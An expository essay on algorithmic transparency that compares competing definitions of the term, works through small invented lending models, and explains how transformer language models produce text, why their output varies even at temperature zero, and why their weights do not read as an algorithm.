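# Algorithmic transparency and its limits in neural networks and generative AI

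## What algorithmic transparency means

Algorithmic transparency is the degree to which a person can know and understand how an algorithm turns its input into its output. An algorithm is a procedure definite enough for a machine to carry out, such as sorting a list of names or scoring a loan application. People have wanted to see inside such procedures since at least the 1970s, when lenders adopted automated credit scoring, and the demand spread as courts, hospitals and newsrooms began using algorithms. The phrase "algorithmic transparency" is more recent. It appeared in a PCWorld headline about the US Federal Trade Commission's concerns in April 2015, and in 2016 two academic papers used it with quite different meanings. Others have added meanings since. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, attributes the opacity of many AI systems to their complexity and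 to their being trained rather than programmed, and he finds little agreement about the terms researchers use to discuss a remedy.

That disagreement is only partly about words, because the same system can be transparent in one sense but not in another. A very small example is enough to show where the senses differ.

### A model small enough to read

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay, and uses this (invented) formula:

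log-odds of repayment = −1 + 0.3 × (years in job) − 1.2 × (missed payments)

The odds are the chance of repaying divided by the chance of not repaying, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and anything above zero means repayment is more likely than not. If the log-odds are z, the probability of repayment is 1 / (1 + e^−z). An applicant with five years in the job and one missed payment has log-odds of −1 + 1.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which is a probability of 0.33. Without the missed payment, the log-odds would be 0.5, a probability of 0.62. Statisticians call this kind of formula a logistic regression.

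It is also a model in the machine learning sense, which is a function from inputs to an output with adjustable numbers called weights (here −1, 0.3 and −1.2). The lender doesn't have to choose the weights by hand. In training, a learning algorithm goes through records of past loans, compares the model's predictions with what happened, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. As Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, any machine learning system therefore has at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one it produces. A good deal of confusion about transparency comes from people not saying which of the two they mean.

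A neural network consists of many such formulas connected together. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next, and a "deep" network has many layers. Their ancestor, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, could consist of a single output unit that returned one if its weighted sum passed a threshold and zero otherwise. Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve gives the repayment model, so the lender's readable formula is already a neural network with one unit. Whatever makes large networks hard to understand must therefore arise somewhere between that one unit and the billions of weights in a modern language model.

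### One phrase, three meanings

In one of the two 2016 papers, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska examined algorithmic transparency in journalism. They presented case studies of algorithms in news production (programs that select or write stories) to fifty people from the news media and academia, and asked what a news organisation could usefully reveal about such systems. The answers fell into four layers: the data, the model, the inferences it makes and the interface through which readers encounter it. In the Columbia Journalism Review, Diakopoulos adds that a disclosure also has to cover the people involved, because they are so entangled in these systems.

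Transparency in this sense is disclosure: somebody who holds information about a system hands it to somebody who doesn't. How much they hand over is a matter of policy. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which convened the workshop with Diakopoulos, has also published a report on algorithmic accountability, according to which a disclosure policy would need to fix which factors or metrics to reveal, how often, and in what form, and would need a boundary, which in effect decides how much stays a trade secret. Our lender might satisfy such a policy with one sentence saying that it considers time in the job and missed payments. An applicant who reads that sentence knows the factors and still can't compute a single score. (Nor does the sentence make the factors fair, which is a separate demand.)

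*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) examines what machine learning researchers mean when they call a model interpretable. It divides transparency into three levels, which are transparency of the whole model (simulatability), of its parts (decomposability), and of the learning algorithm. Only the last is called "algorithmic transparency". It means understanding the training procedure well enough to prove things about it in advance, such as that it will settle on a single solution even for data nobody has yet seen. We can do this for linear models but, according to Lipton, not for deep networks. Algorithmic transparency in this sense concerns how training produces a model's weights, not how those weights handle a given applicant, so "training transparency" would be a plainer name.

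Three years later, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of roughly 400 publications, kept Lipton's three labels but changed the meaning of the third, algorithmic transparency. It defines the term as the user's ability to understand the process by which the model produces any given output from its input. This is the sense used in the opening sentence above, and the one most people would guess from the phrase. The survey adds the condition that the model "has to be fully explorable by means of mathematical analysis and methods". It is surprisingly hard to say whether a neural network meets this condition, and it helps to understand Lipton's other two levels first.

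### Working the whole, reading the parts

A model is simulatable if a person can use the inputs and weights to work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The repayment formula takes two multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and an exponential, which a pocket calculator can handle. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacities are limited enough that people could disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. That seems right, since a billion multiplications would take about 32 years at one per second without a break.

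A person may be able to trace one of a model's decisions without being able to take in the whole model. A decision tree, for example, is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and a tree twenty questions deep can have about a million endpoints. Any one applicant answers at most twenty questions, so a person can easily trace one decision but cannot take in the whole tree. Lipton allows that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the model's size and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. Creel asks whether a program would count as transparent if the only path anyone could trace were the failure case that immediately produces an error message. She concludes that tracing paths, however many, does not amount to understanding the whole, since the possible inputs are endless, and that a person needs to understand how the parts work together.

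Decomposability requires that each of those parts, whether an input, a parameter or a calculation, have a meaning that a person can state. In the repayment model, the parameter 0.3 is what each year in the job adds to the log-odds, so each year multiplies the odds by e^0.3, or about 1.35. A missed payment multiplies them by about 0.30, so four years in the job make up for one missed payment. A loan officer could tell the applicant who scored −0.7 that she would reach an even chance after another two years and four months in the same job, if nothing else changed.

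Such readings are easy to over-trust, because a weight can have a clear meaning inside the formula without showing how the input affects the outcome in the world. In Lipton's example, a model relates flu risk to vaccination, and the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, if income were added to the repayment formula and the model trained again, the 0.3 might shrink or change sign, even though every individual prediction stayed about as good as before. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues pass on a related caution about logistic regression. Its coefficients also reflect differences between people that the model leaves out, so it is risky to read them as the size of a real effect.

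Linear models are not always decomposable or simulatable. A linear model stops being decomposable if an input such as "years in job" is renamed "variable 17", or computed from several other quantities in a complicated way, even though the model's arithmetic is unchanged. With ten thousand inputs, it stops being simulatable too. Lipton therefore warns that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

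The two papers also disagree about how the levels relate. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nest them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A decision tree moves from the strictest class to the loosest as it grows. Lipton describes a trade-off instead of a nesting. The training of linear models is better understood, but they often need heavily processed inputs to match deep networks, which work on raw or nearly raw data. The formula with "variable 17" seems to settle the disagreement in Lipton's favour, since anyone can work it by hand but nobody can say what it is weighing.

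### A network whose arithmetic is all on view

Now for the condition about mathematical analysis. Here is another invented model for the same lender, this time with a hidden layer of two units, where max(0, …) means "replace a negative result with zero":

a = max(0, 0.4 × years − 0.9 × missed − 0.5)

b = max(0, −0.2 × years + 1.1 × missed + 0.3)

log-odds of repayment = −0.6 + 0.9 × a − 1.6 × b

For the applicant with five years in the job and one missed payment, a is 0.6, b is 0.4, and the log-odds are −0.7, the same as before. Without the missed payment they would be 0.75, so it lowered her log-odds by 1.45. For someone with one year in the job, it would have lowered them by 1.76. No single weight in the network gives the effect of a missed payment any longer, because that effect depends on the rest of the application. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce error without naming them, so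 labels such as "steadiness" for a and "trouble" for b are a reader's interpretation.

Even so, this network can be fully explored by mathematical analysis. Each hidden unit is either at zero or above it, so there are at most four cases to consider (one of them never arises for a real applicant), and within each case the model is a plain linear formula. A person with graph paper could work out everything the network could ever do in an afternoon. But with 300 hidden units there are up to 2^300 cases, about 10^90, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The mathematics is no deeper, and one can still run the network on any input and calculate how the output would respond to a small change in that input. But nobody can go through all the cases and say what the network does in general.

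Whether a neural network is algorithmically transparent depends on what "fully explorable" means. If it means that mathematics can describe every step, all neural networks qualify. If it means that a person can use the mathematics to find out how the model will behave in every situation, large networks do not. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues evidently intend the stricter meaning, because multi-layer networks fail on all three levels in their table of model types. They say elsewhere that a single perceptron is simulatable. However, the table rates whole families of models, so very small multi-layer networks get the same rating as enormous ones. The nine-weight model above would fail in the table, even though it would pass any test of transparency that a person could carry out by hand.

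Their stated reason is even odder. They write that a linear model qualifies because its error surface can be understood, while that of a deep network may be opaque and the solution has to be approximated by heuristic methods. The error surface (or loss landscape) plots the error on the training data for every possible setting of the weights, and training searches it for a point where the error is low. This reason concerns how the network got its weights, which is Lipton's subject, whereas the definition concerns how the finished network gets from input to output.

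Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist and philosopher, calls the two problems inference-opacity and training-opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists this distinction among several competing ones in the recent literature. Inference-opacity concerns why a network gives the output y for the input x, while training-opacity concerns why its weights ended up with the values they have, given the training data. Søgaard argues that the two are independent. Training starts from random weights, and by extreme luck a random draw could match the weights that another network reached after seeing thousands of examples. The two networks would then compute the same thing and be equally hard to follow, although only one had been trained.

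He then asks which properties of deep networks make them opaque, and tests each by adding it to a small model that everyone agrees is readable. Continuous quantities don't make the model opaque. Neither does nonlinearity, since people can understand an income tax with a threshold, which is nonlinear. He thinks internal quantities with no stated meaning don't make it opaque either, as long as there are few of them. Only size produces inference-opacity. Training-opacity comes from learning from small batches of data in a way that depends on their order, and it can occur even in a network with two weights if nobody recorded what data it was trained on and in what order.

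This is persuasive about why nobody can keep a whole large network in mind, but it seems less complete as an account of why nobody can say what its parts do. If the original repayment formula had a million inputs, each properly documented, it would be opaque by Søgaard's test, as would a network with a million weights. But a reader could look up what any weight in the formula is for, which generally isn't possible for the weights in a network. Lipton's decomposability captures that difference, which a parameter count misses.

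### Knowing every step and not the rule

It seems strange to call a system opaque when every number in it can be inspected. The speaker in AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, a talk held in the University of Southampton's archive, finds it puzzling that leading designers call their systems in some sense inexplicable, even though we know everything that goes on within artificial neural networks and tend to know the data and training methods too. The question is what the designers lack.

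Creel offers probably the most useful definition, which separates three kinds of knowledge about a computational system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, as a set of high-level rules. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, with the hardware and data used. Any of the three can be present without the others.

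The repayment model is functionally transparent to anyone who has read the formula. But suppose a clerk's file gives time in the job in months, and the program reads it as years. Sixty "years" and one missed payment produce a score of 15.8, so the program rates the applicant as almost certain to repay. The algorithm and the code are both correct, so only someone who looks at that run, with that file, will find the mistake. Creel describes similar real cases. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, which no study of the program would reveal. A score that predicts reoffending from prior arrests inherits any racial skew in the arrests. At the structural level, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey built the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about.

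With a neural network, the gap is instead in functional transparency, which is knowledge of the rule that the individual steps add up to. Creel notes that someone with the weights and an image could trace the response of every unit through the layers and so predict how the network will classify the image. For smaller networks, then, we do know how the algorithm runs in code. But the trace doesn't reveal why the classification succeeded, how much each unit contributed, or why another network trained for the same job follows a different pattern. So even with a complete record of the steps, we know how the learning algorithm works but not how the learned one gets its result.

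It is possible to improve one kind of transparency without improving the others. To find out what led an image classifier to apply the label "dumbbell", Google researchers started from random noise and altered it step by step to raise the network's score for that label. The resulting pictures showed arms as well as dumbbells, presumably because the training photographs had rarely shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it exposed a fact about the data, but it left the network's general rule about as obscure as before.

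Creel gives two reasons for wanting transparency even when a model's predictions are good. One is explanation, which on some leading accounts in the philosophy of science requires access to the parts and their causal relations. The other is detecting errors that cannot be checked for in any other way. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretations when the score a model was trained to maximise leaves out something they care about, such as fairness or legality. Doboszewski and Elder are less convinced that transparency is always necessary. Scientists trusted microscopes before they understood them, and the two argue that astronomers imaging black holes can rely on an opaque method so long as other methods provide independent checks on its results. This argument does not apply where the opaque system is the only source of the answer.

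### Secrecy, expertise and scale

The discussion so far has assumed a skilled person with full access. Most people who encounter an algorithm have neither, and the sociological literature starts from them. *How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) examines systems that classify and rank people and their messages, from spam filters to credit scoring, and distinguishes three forms of opacity. First, a company or a state may keep the workings secret. Second, the person affected may lack the technical training to understand them. Third, even an expert who can read the code may struggle to understand the system, which Burrell traces to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

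Each form of opacity calls for a different remedy. Disclosure, whether voluntary or required by law, addresses secrecy. Teaching or better presentation addresses a lack of expertise, and the gains can be large even for simple models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey cites a study of how to communicate the results of a logistic regression, in which users estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when the results were given as probabilities and 46% of the time when they were given as natural frequencies. "A probability of 0.33" and "33 out of every 100 applicants like you repay" contain the same information, but the second is apparently much easier to use. Because such differences matter, the survey includes the audience in its definition of explainability. None of these remedies resolves the mismatch of scale. Creel sets aside secrecy and inexpertise at the outset because she wants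 to know what remains when both are gone.

Disclosure and understandability are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, may be understandable but undisclosed. It is proprietary, and so a black box to everyone outside the company. But Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, report that its documentation suggests it isn't too complex to understand. If so, a defendant's lawyer who obtained the formula could check it line by line, as the loan applicant could check hers.

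In the reverse case, a developer publishes all the weights of a large neural network, so anyone can download them, run the network and record every number it computes. How the finished network gets from input to output is no longer secret, but an expert who reads the file finds billions of numbers like the 0.4 and the −1.6 in the two-unit model above, with no explanation of what they are for.

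## How a transformer turns a prompt into text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Given some text, a program uses the transformer's weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A second, much simpler program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the transformer runs again on the longer text. This process repeats several hundred times to produce a reply of a few hundred words.

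Each operation in a round is easy to do on paper when there are few numbers, so small invented examples can show how it works. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) provides realistic sizes by listing the dimensions of two models whose weights anyone can download.

### Tokens and vectors

A tokenizer cuts a prompt, such as "The bank refused the loan because she had missed a", into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. The list for gpt-oss has 201,088 entries. Common words usually have their own entry, while the tokenizer splits rare ones into several tokens. The transformer receives only the token numbers, not the letters.

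The program then looks up each token in a table of weights and copies out one row, the token's embedding vector. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and in gpt-oss each row has 2,880 of them. This table and a second one of the same size, which the model uses at the end, together hold 1.16 billion weights.

A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so a transformer needs another way to represent word order. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine values to each embedding, using a different pattern for each position. The gpt-oss models instead rotate some of the vectors in the attention calculation by an angle that depends on position, so the result depends on how far apart two tokens are.

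### Attention

So far the vector for "a" contains nothing about loans or missing things. Attention is the step that brings in information from other positions. At each position the model multiplies the current vector by three grids of weights (matrices) to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find how much position 10 should take from position 9, it multiplies the query at position 10 by the key at position 9, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, and a large one means a close match. The matches then determine how much of each value vector goes into the output. For all positions at once, the formula is

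Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked in rows, and d is the number of entries in one query or key. Softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

softmax(s)ᵢ = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

Suppose the text is only "missed a" and d is 4. The query at "a" is (1, 2, 0, 1), the key at "missed" is (1, 1, 3, 1), and the key at "a" is (2, −1, 1, 0). The dot products are 4 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives attention scores of 2 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 for "missed" and 0.12 for "a". If the value vectors are (3, 1) and (−1, 2), the output is 0.88 × (3, 1) + 0.12 × (−1, 2), or about (2.52, 1.12).

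Dividing by √d offsets the tendency of vectors with more entries to have larger dot products. Without it, the scores could be far apart, and softmax exaggerates large differences. With 64 entries, a typical dot product of random vectors is about 8 in size. Scores of 8 and 0 would give the first token a weight of 0.9997, but dividing them by √64, or 8, reduces that weight to 0.73. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that weights as extreme as 0.9997 would slow training, because small adjustments would then have almost no effect.

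The model also sets the score for any later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Each position can therefore use only itself and earlier positions.

A transformer does this many times. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 2,304 heads in total, and each head has its own queries. In every other layer, the heads can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. OpenAI also added a learned term to the denominator of the softmax so that a head can give every token little weight. If that term were 1, the weights of 0.88 and 0.12 would drop to 0.79 and 0.11, and no token would receive the remaining tenth.

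Vaswani and colleagues suggested that inspecting attention weights could make models easier to interpret. But the 0.88 is only the share of one value vector in one head's output, and it doesn't measure how much "missed" influenced the reply.

### The feed-forward layers and the running sum

After attention comes a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Vaswani and colleagues give it as

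FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

This network works like the lender's two-unit network, but it has thousands of hidden units and outputs a vector instead of a single score. W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants like the −0.5 and 0.3 in the lender's network.

Neither attention nor the feed-forward network replaces the vector at a position. Each adds its output to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Say the stream at "a" starts as (0.5, −1). Adding the attention output makes it (3.02, 0.12). A feed-forward network with one hidden unit might compute max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of the stream, and get 1.78. If the unit's output weights are (0, 0.5), it adds (0, 0.89), and the stream becomes (3.02, 1.01). (A real model also rescales the numbers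 before each step and passes the heads' combined output through one more matrix.)

gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers with two additions per layer, so the final vector is exactly the token's embedding plus 72 other vectors. The sum is easy to write down, but the arithmetic doesn't show what any of its terms mean.

In gpt-oss, the feed-forward part of each layer contains 128 separate networks, called "experts". A small matrix, the router, scores all 128 for the current token, and only the four with the highest scores run. The model then combines their outputs using a softmax over the four scores. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a developer add weights without adding much computation per token.

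### Choosing a token

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the final vector at the last position with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the scores for the next token, usually called logits. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the final vector is (2, 1). If the output vectors are (1, 0) for "payment", (0, 1) for "deadline" and (1, −2) for "bus", the scores are 2, 1 and 0.

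Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, with one extra setting, the temperature T, by which the program divides every score first:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T))

| Temperature | "payment" | "deadline" | "bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs take the highest-scoring token instead, which is known as greedy decoding. (Some rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

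At other temperatures the program chooses a token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe this choice as a lookup in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run. The program lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number in that range, and takes the token whose segment contains the number. At temperature 1, "payment" covers 0 to 0.67 and "deadline" covers 0.67 to 0.91, so a draw of 0.70 gives "deadline". At temperature 0.5, the same draw gives "payment". The draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed.

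Many programs drop unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1, either k = 2 or p = 0.9 would remove "bus" and raise the probabilities of the other two tokens to 0.73 and 0.27.

The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end token or the reply reaches a length limit. To save time, the program caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, but it could recompute them all from the text. A draw affects later rounds only through the token it selects. That token can still greatly affect the rest of the reply, since everything after "deadline" has to follow on from it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^94 different sequences.

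Models that "reason" before answering use the same loop. They first generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and then generate the answer with that text as part of their input. A product may or may not show the chain of thought to the user.

### Five centuries for one token

A large transformer is far from simulatable in Lipton's sense. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation every second without stopping would need about 500 years to process a single token.

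This count has to be adjusted for a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for any one token, which reduces the time from about 7,400 years to about 325. Someone tracing one token could leave over 110 billion weights unread, but she wouldn't know which ones until she had calculated the router's scores in each layer. There are about 10.7 million ways to pick four experts out of 128, and the next token may need a different four in every layer.

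The count also leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which involve no stored weights. These add little for a short prompt, but at the longest input gpt-oss-120b accepts, 131,072 tokens, they come to about 39 billion operations per token, nearly four times the work done with the weights. Reasoning increases the total further because the model has to generate more tokens. OpenAI reports that the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, writes over 20,000 tokens of reasoning on average for each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. Computing those tokens by hand would take about 4.6 million years per problem.

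A person doing one operation a second could work through a network of about 14,000 weights in an eight-hour day. For one token, gpt-oss-120b uses more than 300,000 times as many weights, so it is hard to see how it could meet even a generous reading of "reasonable time".

### What surrounds the model in a product

In a deployed product, the transformer usually receives more text than the user typed. The developer usually puts a system prompt before the user's text, with instructions the user may never see. In gpt-oss, for example, a line in the system prompt sets the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high. The product then adds the earlier conversation. It may also search a collection of documents and paste in the passages it finds, a technique called retrieval.

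A model with access to tools can also generate text meant for other software instead of the user, such as a web search or a few lines of code to run. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues generating from there. In Hydari and Iqbal's running example, a customer asks for a refund. The model looks up the order first in one run, asks a clarifying question in another, and passes the case to a human in a third. These differences can start with a single sampled token or outside the model, for example if the order database has changed or a search has timed out.

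Filters may block or rewrite the prompt or the output. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where language models' data comes from, counts prompt processing, output filters and changes made for display as grey zones between the model and its environment, because some systems have them and others don't. A product may also route requests among several models, or switch to a second model when the first fails, so two users who send the same prompt may be using different weights.

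The importance of these layers became visible in spring 2026, when users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the software around the models. In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Later that month it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, so Claude had less and less record of why it had started its work. In April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. When it later tested that line on a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says its API, through which programs call the models directly, was unaffected. Even with full access to its own systems,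 the company couldn't reproduce the problems at first and took more than a week to find the bug.

### Different text at temperature zero

The same model often produces different text from the same input even with greedy decoding, which should give the same text every time because it involves no random sampling.

Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. So the order of the additions affects the total, and a transformer adds billions of numbers.

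The order of the additions can change between runs because a server processes requests from many users together to save time, and the software on its graphics processors (GPUs) splits up sums differently depending on how many requests there are. A user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was, even though nothing from other users' messages gets into it. Thinking Machines' September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this explanation, as does *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). The post argues that a popular explanation, that GPUs divide a sum among many cores and might add the parts in whatever order the cores finish, is mostly wrong. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gives identical results down to the last bit.

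Thinking Machines measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It sent the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fixed-order software, after some optimisation, took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, up from 26.

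A rounding error can change the choice of token only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, checked this at 32,640 prediction steps of a small Qwen model, running each text alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%, and the two best scores were within 0.05 of each other at every one of those steps. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. Batching also changed nothing when numbers were stored in 32 bits instead of 16, which took about twice the memory and computation. With bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format in common use, the top token changed at 320 steps, or about 1%. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also found far more instability with bfloat16 than with the finer 16-bit format,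 and the amount of instability varied with the number of GPUs.

Even one per cent adds up over the length of a reply. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a version of the model further and gave it 256 school mathematics questions. Its answers averaged 119 tokens, and 53.8% of them differed at some point between batch sizes of 1 and 32. These models are very small, so the percentages may not apply to large ones. The paper also shows that a test can easily miss the problem. On one GPU, batching had no effect at any batch size they tried when inputs were exactly 512 tokens long, but it disturbed more than half of the steps when inputs were 256 tokens long.

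Output from commercial services varies too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that replies from OpenAI's API still diverged across thousands of queries with fixed seeds, though only at a small number of token positions.

### The facts needed to reproduce one reply

To regenerate a particular reply token for token, a person would need to have or know

- the exact weights, including the number format they ran in and which model any router selected;
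- the tokenizer and the template that turned the messages into a single text;
- the complete input to every call of the model, with the system prompt, the conversation, the retrieved passages and the tool results as they stood at the time;
- the temperature and any top-k or top-p limit, along with the random generator and its state if the temperature was above zero;
- the hardware, the software versions and the batch sizes, unless the software adds in a fixed order;
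- the code and settings of whatever parsed, filtered or altered the output.

A seed covers only part of one item. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, it can't keep a web page from changing, so a replay has to use recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again. Published weights aren't enough either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same open-weight model performs differently at different hosting companies, which is consistent with differences in their templates, weight compression and serving software.

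Someone with the weights and the full input could run a looser check by feeding in a recorded reply and seeing whether the model gave each token a high probability. This wouldn't require the seed, and small rounding differences would hardly matter. It would show that the reply was a plausible product of that model and input, which may be all an auditor wants.

The complete record would give what Creel calls run transparency. Someone with the record could replay the run, stop it at any layer, and read all 2,880 numbers in the stream just before the model produced "payment" or "deadline".

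## Why the weights do not read as an algorithm

A lender's ordinary program might contain the line "if missed_payments > 3, refuse". Anyone who reads English can tell what that line does without looking at the rest of the program. A neural network's weights and architecture together also determine everything it computes, but nobody can tell what a single weight, such as 0.0137, does by reading it alone.

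Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program, which is binary instructions without the variable names and comments. The architecture corresponds to the processor, and the activations, the numbers the network computes while it handles one input, correspond to the contents of memory. A reader can't interpret even y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight sets how strongly one activation affects another, so a reader has to understand both activations to understand the weight.

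Engineers have reverse engineered compiled programs as large as operating systems, so size alone doesn't make it hopeless to recover an algorithm from a network's weights. They can do this because a program's memory divides into variables, most of which hold one thing each. It is much less clear that a network's activations divide up this way.

### Many files for one function

A single weight means little on its own in the lender's two-unit network. Unit a computes max(0, 0.4 × years − 0.9 × missed − 0.5), and the final formula multiplies the result by 0.9. If someone multiplies the three numbers inside the unit by 10 and divides the 0.9 by 10, the unit computes max(0, 4 × years − 9 × missed − 5) and its output weight is 0.09. Every applicant's score stays the same. For the applicant with five years in the job and one missed payment, a rises from 0.6 to 6, but its contribution to the log-odds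 is still 0.54.

The weight on "years" is 0.4 in one file and 4 in the other, and neither is more correct. The product of the weights along the path from input to output is 0.36 in both files (0.4 × 0.9 and 4 × 0.09). Whenever the unit is above zero, each additional year adds 0.36 to the log-odds through this unit.

The order of the units is just as arbitrary. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the output of a hidden layer as

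Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and the constant going into unit j, aⱼ holds the weights coming out of it, and σ is a simple function such as the clip at zero. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the units can trade places as long as each takes its weights along. Four units have 24 orderings, and a thousand have about 10^2567. In networks that use the function tanh instead of the clip, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also changes nothing. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) therefore counts 2^N × N! equivalent settings for a layer of N units, which is 384 for four. With the clip there are infinitely many, because any positive number will do in place of the 10. The 128 experts in a layer of gpt-oss can trade places as well, if the rows of the router move with them.

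Zhao and Walters (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attribute a significant portion of the redundancy in networks' weights to symmetries, such as reordering or rescaling units, that change the weights but not the function the network computes. These symmetries don't make a network harder to follow, just as shuffling the functions in a source file doesn't make it harder to read. They affect only how the network is written down, and a convention could remove many of them, for instance by scaling every unit to a standard size and sorting the units. But they make comparing two networks' weights number by number nearly useless. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data end up with very different weights while computing similar functions, and reordering the units may bring the weights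 much closer together. Some networks also have symmetries beyond reordering and scaling, and the paper's experiments suggest that these become more likely with depth.

The coordinates of the residual stream, the running sum that each layer of a transformer adds to, are even more arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could multiply every word embedding by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that follow. All the coordinates would change, but the model would behave identically. The paper treats the residual stream the same way. So there is no particular reason for a single entry, such as number 1,402 of the 2,880 in the gpt-oss stream, to stand for anything.

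Hidden units are different because the clip acts on each number separately. Clipping the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which clipping leaves unchanged. The result depends on which way the axes point, so the axes of a hidden layer are special, unlike those of the stream. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for an axis of this kind. If any single numbers in a transformer correspond to a program's variables, neuron activations are the obvious candidates.

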